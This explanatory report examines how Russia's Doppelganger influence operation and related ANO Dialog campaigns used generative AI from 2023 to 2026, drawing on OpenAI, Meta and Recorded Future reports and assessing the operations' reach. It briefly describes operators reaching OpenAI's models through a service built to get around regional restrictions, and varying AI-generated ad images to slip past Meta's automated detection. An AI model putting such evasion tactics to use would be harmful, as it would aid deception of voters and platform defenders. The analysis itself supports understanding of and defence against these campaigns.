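Meta sees the accounts, Pages and ads on Facebook and Instagram, including many that it blocks before anyone else sees them. It looks for fake identities and coordination, regardless of what the accounts post, so it is well placed to tell whether an operation is getting past its defenses. It knows less about how the operators made their content. Unless they used Meta's own AI tools, Meta has to infer from the text or image itself that AI generated it, much as Insikt Group did with Election Watch.

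### OpenAI's four account clusters

On 30 May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations in three months, including Doppelganger. It had banned four clusters of accounts, grouped by shared behavior, that were used by people acting on Doppelganger's behalf. Each cluster worked differently, which suggested to OpenAI that the operation had separate teams for separate jobs. The company did not publish how many accounts there were or how much text they had generated.

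The first cluster used OpenAI's models to write short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and for 9GAG, a site where people share memes and funny videos. The memes and videos posted with the comments apparently did not come from the models, and some of the memes were years old. The 9GAG accounts, which typically had pictures of celebrities or cats, posted in channels about pets, sports and dating. In the "Motor Vehicles" channel, one of them posted a collage of news footage about Gaza with an AI-written comment about Ukraine and the US border. After each post, three to five other accounts would reply with something like "hahaha" or "lol", but they never engaged with anyone else's content.

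This cluster reached the models through a service that helped people in Russia get around OpenAI's regional restrictions. The service was linked to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic, and OpenAI cut off its access.

The second cluster translated Russian articles into English and French. Many of the translations appeared on rrn[.]media, the website of Recent Reliable News. The Russian texts seemed to be original, so the operation probably still had its own writers and used the model to translate their work. The cluster also wrote short comments about the articles for social media.

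The third cluster worked in French. It used the models to write some articles and to proofread and correct others, then published them on franceeteu[.]today, another website researchers had attributed to Doppelganger. Of the activity OpenAI reported, this was the closest to what Insikt Group had suspected about Election Watch. But OpenAI did not say how many articles its models had written and how many they had only corrected.

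The fourth cluster took German content from Grenzezank, one of the invented outlets described in the 2023 report, and turned it into short posts for a Facebook Group and Page of the same name.

Some operators also asked for cartoons of prominent European politicians and critics of Russia, and OpenAI's models refused. The refusals probably did not hinder the operation much, because the leaked SDA files mention cartoonists among the people who produced the company's content. Recorded Future later found cartoons on 9GAG that closely resembled those in the files.

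In November 2024, Recorded Future also disagreed with part of OpenAI's attribution, assigning the 9GAG posts to SDA's Operation Undercut rather than to Doppelganger. But OpenAI had found that a single cluster produced both the 9GAG comments and the comments on X that accompanied links to Doppelganger's websites. Perhaps the same SDA team wrote text for both operations. Either way, SDA was using OpenAI's models, but the reaction on 9GAG may reveal little about Doppelganger's own audience.

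### Grenzezank and Election Watch

Of the six invented outlets described by Recorded Future's Insikt Group, only Grenzezank also appears in OpenAI's case study. Insikt Group had described it at some length in 2023 without suggesting that AI wrote its articles. OpenAI's finding doesn't contradict that account, because operators gave the model Grenzezank articles and got Facebook posts back. People or another model could have written the articles.

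It is unclear how many of the posts appeared on Facebook. In the same month, Franklin and colleagues reported that Doppelganger's fictitious brands were no longer on Meta's apps. Meta may already have removed the Grenzezank Page and Group, or OpenAI may have been describing posts from some months earlier. Neither company gave dates that would settle this.

OpenAI's case study does not mention Election Watch. This is only weak evidence against Insikt Group's finding, because OpenAI was describing accounts it banned in the spring of 2024. Whoever produced Election Watch's articles in 2023 could have used other accounts or another company's model. The case study shows that people working for Doppelganger used generative AI for several kinds of writing within months of the 2023 report, which makes the suspicion about Election Watch more plausible but does not confirm it.

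### Meta's statements on AI, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, Franklin and colleagues wrote that they had not seen any new AI-driven tactic that would impede Meta's ability to disrupt influence operations. They gave several examples of AI use, such as posters for a fictitious Sikh movement and comments from an Israel-based network, but none from Doppelganger. Their claim was also fairly narrow, because operators could use AI to write faster and with fewer mistakes and still lose their accounts just as quickly.

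By August, Meta had found AI-generated images in Doppelganger's ads. Franklin and colleagues thought the operators wanted unique pictures to avoid automated detection. A platform can program its systems to recognize copies of a picture it has blocked, so an advertiser who expects to be blocked constantly needs new ones. The operators had also tried changing the colors of a single picture, which made it look defective.

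In one ad aimed at France, the operators asked what happens if you escape from stress with a glass of wine. They tried to run the same text several times with different pictures of a wine glass, all likely AI-generated. The link would have taken readers to a fake copy of the magazine *Sciences Humaines*, where an article blamed heavy drinking on President Macron's alleged plans to send soldiers to Ukraine. Franklin and colleagues reported that Meta blocked the ad before anyone saw it, and that the operation's AI images had obvious defects, which suggested little or no quality control. The pictures didn't need to be good to vary the ad, as long as they were new to Meta's systems.

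In the same report, Meta wrote that Doppelganger appeared to use AI to generate posts and translate its content. Meta cited public reports by OpenAI and by antibot4navalny, a group that investigates Russian influence campaigns, so its statement shouldn't count as independent confirmation of OpenAI's findings. Across all the operations it tracked, Meta judged that AI had brought "only incremental" gains in productivity and content generation.

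Two years later, in August 2026, Meta reported that it had identified generative AI use in every CIB network its report described. The uses ranged from fake profile photos to systems that produced text, pictures and video almost automatically. Meta maintained that its behavioral detection still worked. It had found the networks through their behavior, their technical traces and the connections between accounts, which AI-written text does little to hide.

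The claim about "every" network is less dramatic than it sounds, because a single AI-generated profile photo would be enough for a network to count. A more serious problem with Meta's evidence for its defenses is that the sample contains only networks that it caught. The sample can show that using AI did not protect those networks from detection, but not how many others went unnoticed. Meta was somewhat cautious about the future and expected the scale and speed of automated operations to matter more than the quality of their content.

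Meta's clearest examples of AI use by the organizations behind Doppelganger come from a newer campaign by ANO Dialog. Meta did not give an example of AI use in Doppelganger's main ad campaign in 2026.

### Doppelganger and ANO Dialog in 2026

In late January 2026, Doppelganger's daily activity on Meta's apps suddenly stopped, and Meta did not explain why. The rest of the operation may well have continued, since DomainTools wrote on 1 March that the website network had operated continuously since 2022.

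The ads returned in March after more than a month's absence, in the same format but now aimed at Hungary ahead of its election. They accused the opposition Tisza party of shadowy deals with Brussels. One claimed that the inner circle of its leader, Péter Magyar, would get rich on European and Hungarian taxpayers' money. Meta detected the campaign and removed it before the election. In late May the operators went back to targeting France and Germany, but not Israel, which had been their third main target.

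Meta removed another Russian network that targeted the Hungarian election and used ads to spread AI-generated content from fake news sites. Meta did not attribute this network to Doppelganger, so its AI-generated content is not evidence about Doppelganger's Hungarian ads.

SDA and ANO Dialog were also running smaller campaigns that differed from the mass advertising. SDA's included the "Pulse" news brands. ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019, had become more active in operations abroad, and Meta attributed two networks to it.

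One network tried to help the Strong Armenia party and the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan in Armenia's parliamentary election of June 2026. It addressed voters in Armenia and Armenians living in Germany, France and the United States. One of its Instagram accounts belonged to "Ani", supposedly a 25-year-old who lived in both Berlin and Yerevan and gave honest opinions about Armenia. Meta judged her likely to be AI-generated. The network also used AI to make videos of its invented people that matched their profile photos, which would once have taken a lot of manual work.

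The other network, which ANO Dialog ran with a Russian public relations firm, targeted Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. Its operators conducted opinion surveys with leading questions and advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. In the United States, they placed favorable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, on websites that publish material for money, while surveying Americans about whether they viewed him positively. Meta did not specify how this network used AI.

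Meta treats these campaigns as offshoots of Doppelganger. Its published reasons are the U.S. Justice Department's earlier allegations and its own findings that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network outsourced work to the same contractor and used similar redirects. These are good reasons to connect the organizations, but "Ani" belongs to the Armenian campaign, and Meta did not report personas like hers in Doppelganger's main ad campaign or on its cloned newspapers.

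### How many people the operation reached

OpenAI and Recorded Future both rated the impact of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. Ratings run from 1, the lowest, to 6, depending on how far content spreads beyond an operation's own accounts. In Category 2, operators post on several platforms but do not attract a significant audience on any of them.

| Source and date | What it assessed | Result |
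|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, December 2023 | Social media posts promoting Doppelganger's articles | "Negligible" views, shares, likes and replies |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Typical posts on 9GAG | 5–10 upvotes, mainly from the campaign's own accounts; 15–200 downvotes |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Typical posts on X | About 1,000 shares, no likes, no replies |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | All activity related to the use of its models | Category 2 |
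| Franklin and colleagues, May 2024 | Doppelganger's efforts to build real audiences on social media | "Largely ineffective" |
| Recorded Future, November 2024 | More than 500 accounts in Operation Undercut | Very little real engagement; Category 2 |
| Meta, February 2025 | Attempts to acquire accounts and run ads on its apps | Vast majority quickly blocked, typically before anyone saw them |

The thousand shares on X are the only large engagement figure, and they probably didn't come from real readers. People who share a post usually leave at least a few likes and replies too. OpenAI concluded that the gap between shares and other engagement pointed to fake amplification.

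These assessments are not entirely independent. Franklin and colleagues supported their own finding by quoting Insikt Group's "negligible" finding, along with similar judgments from the French government and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization. But Meta also had its own data, and OpenAI, Meta and Insikt Group mostly looked at different posts on different platforms, so their agreement is reasonably good evidence that Doppelganger rarely got people to respond.

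Engagement is weaker evidence of how many people saw the content, since most people who read a post or an ad do not react to it. Some of the ads certainly reached users. Franklin and colleagues showed the five that performed best worldwide, which targeted Algeria, Pakistan, India, Poland and Venezuela, but did not publish their view counts. Real users also left comments calling the operation's ads Russian propaganda, which shows that they saw the ads but were not persuaded.

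Meta's data is also weak evidence of Doppelganger's audience elsewhere. Its staff acknowledged in 2024 that they had a limited view of the wider internet, and Meta wrote in February 2025 that the campaign appeared to be running at higher volumes on other platforms. More posts do not necessarily mean more readers, as Insikt Group's 800 accounts had shown. Still, Meta's low estimate is most reliable for Facebook and Instagram.

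In Meta's 2026 account of these organizations, ANO Dialog has the largest audiences. About 9,600 accounts followed at least one of the Armenian network's Facebook Pages, and about 10,400 followed at least one of its Instagram accounts. The network that ran the surveys had about 8,000 followers on Facebook and 900 on Instagram. Meta did not say how many of these followers were real people in the target countries, and some may be counted on both platforms. Even so, the figures suggest more success than Doppelganger's main campaign, which by Meta's account builds no audience. AI may have helped the Armenian network, but the network also shared genuine news articles and was active on TikTok and YouTube, so its following can't be credited to AI alone.

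In both of its 2024 reports, Meta warned against overstating Doppelganger's influence. SDA and its partners work for clients and have to justify their budgets, and Franklin and colleagues pointed out that the operators could use their notoriety to look more effective than they were. Exaggerated accounts can also lead people to distrust elections and accurate information, which helps the operation even if nobody reads its articles. Meta calls this "perception hacking". By August 2024, Franklin and colleagues thought Doppelganger had gained far more from its reputation than from deceiving anyone.

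Meta would prefer people to believe that influence operations fail on its apps, while Recorded Future has the opposite incentive. In its 2023 report, Recorded Future called Doppelganger's activity highly sophisticated and suggested it could erode public trust in the long term, but its analysts had found almost no engagement either.
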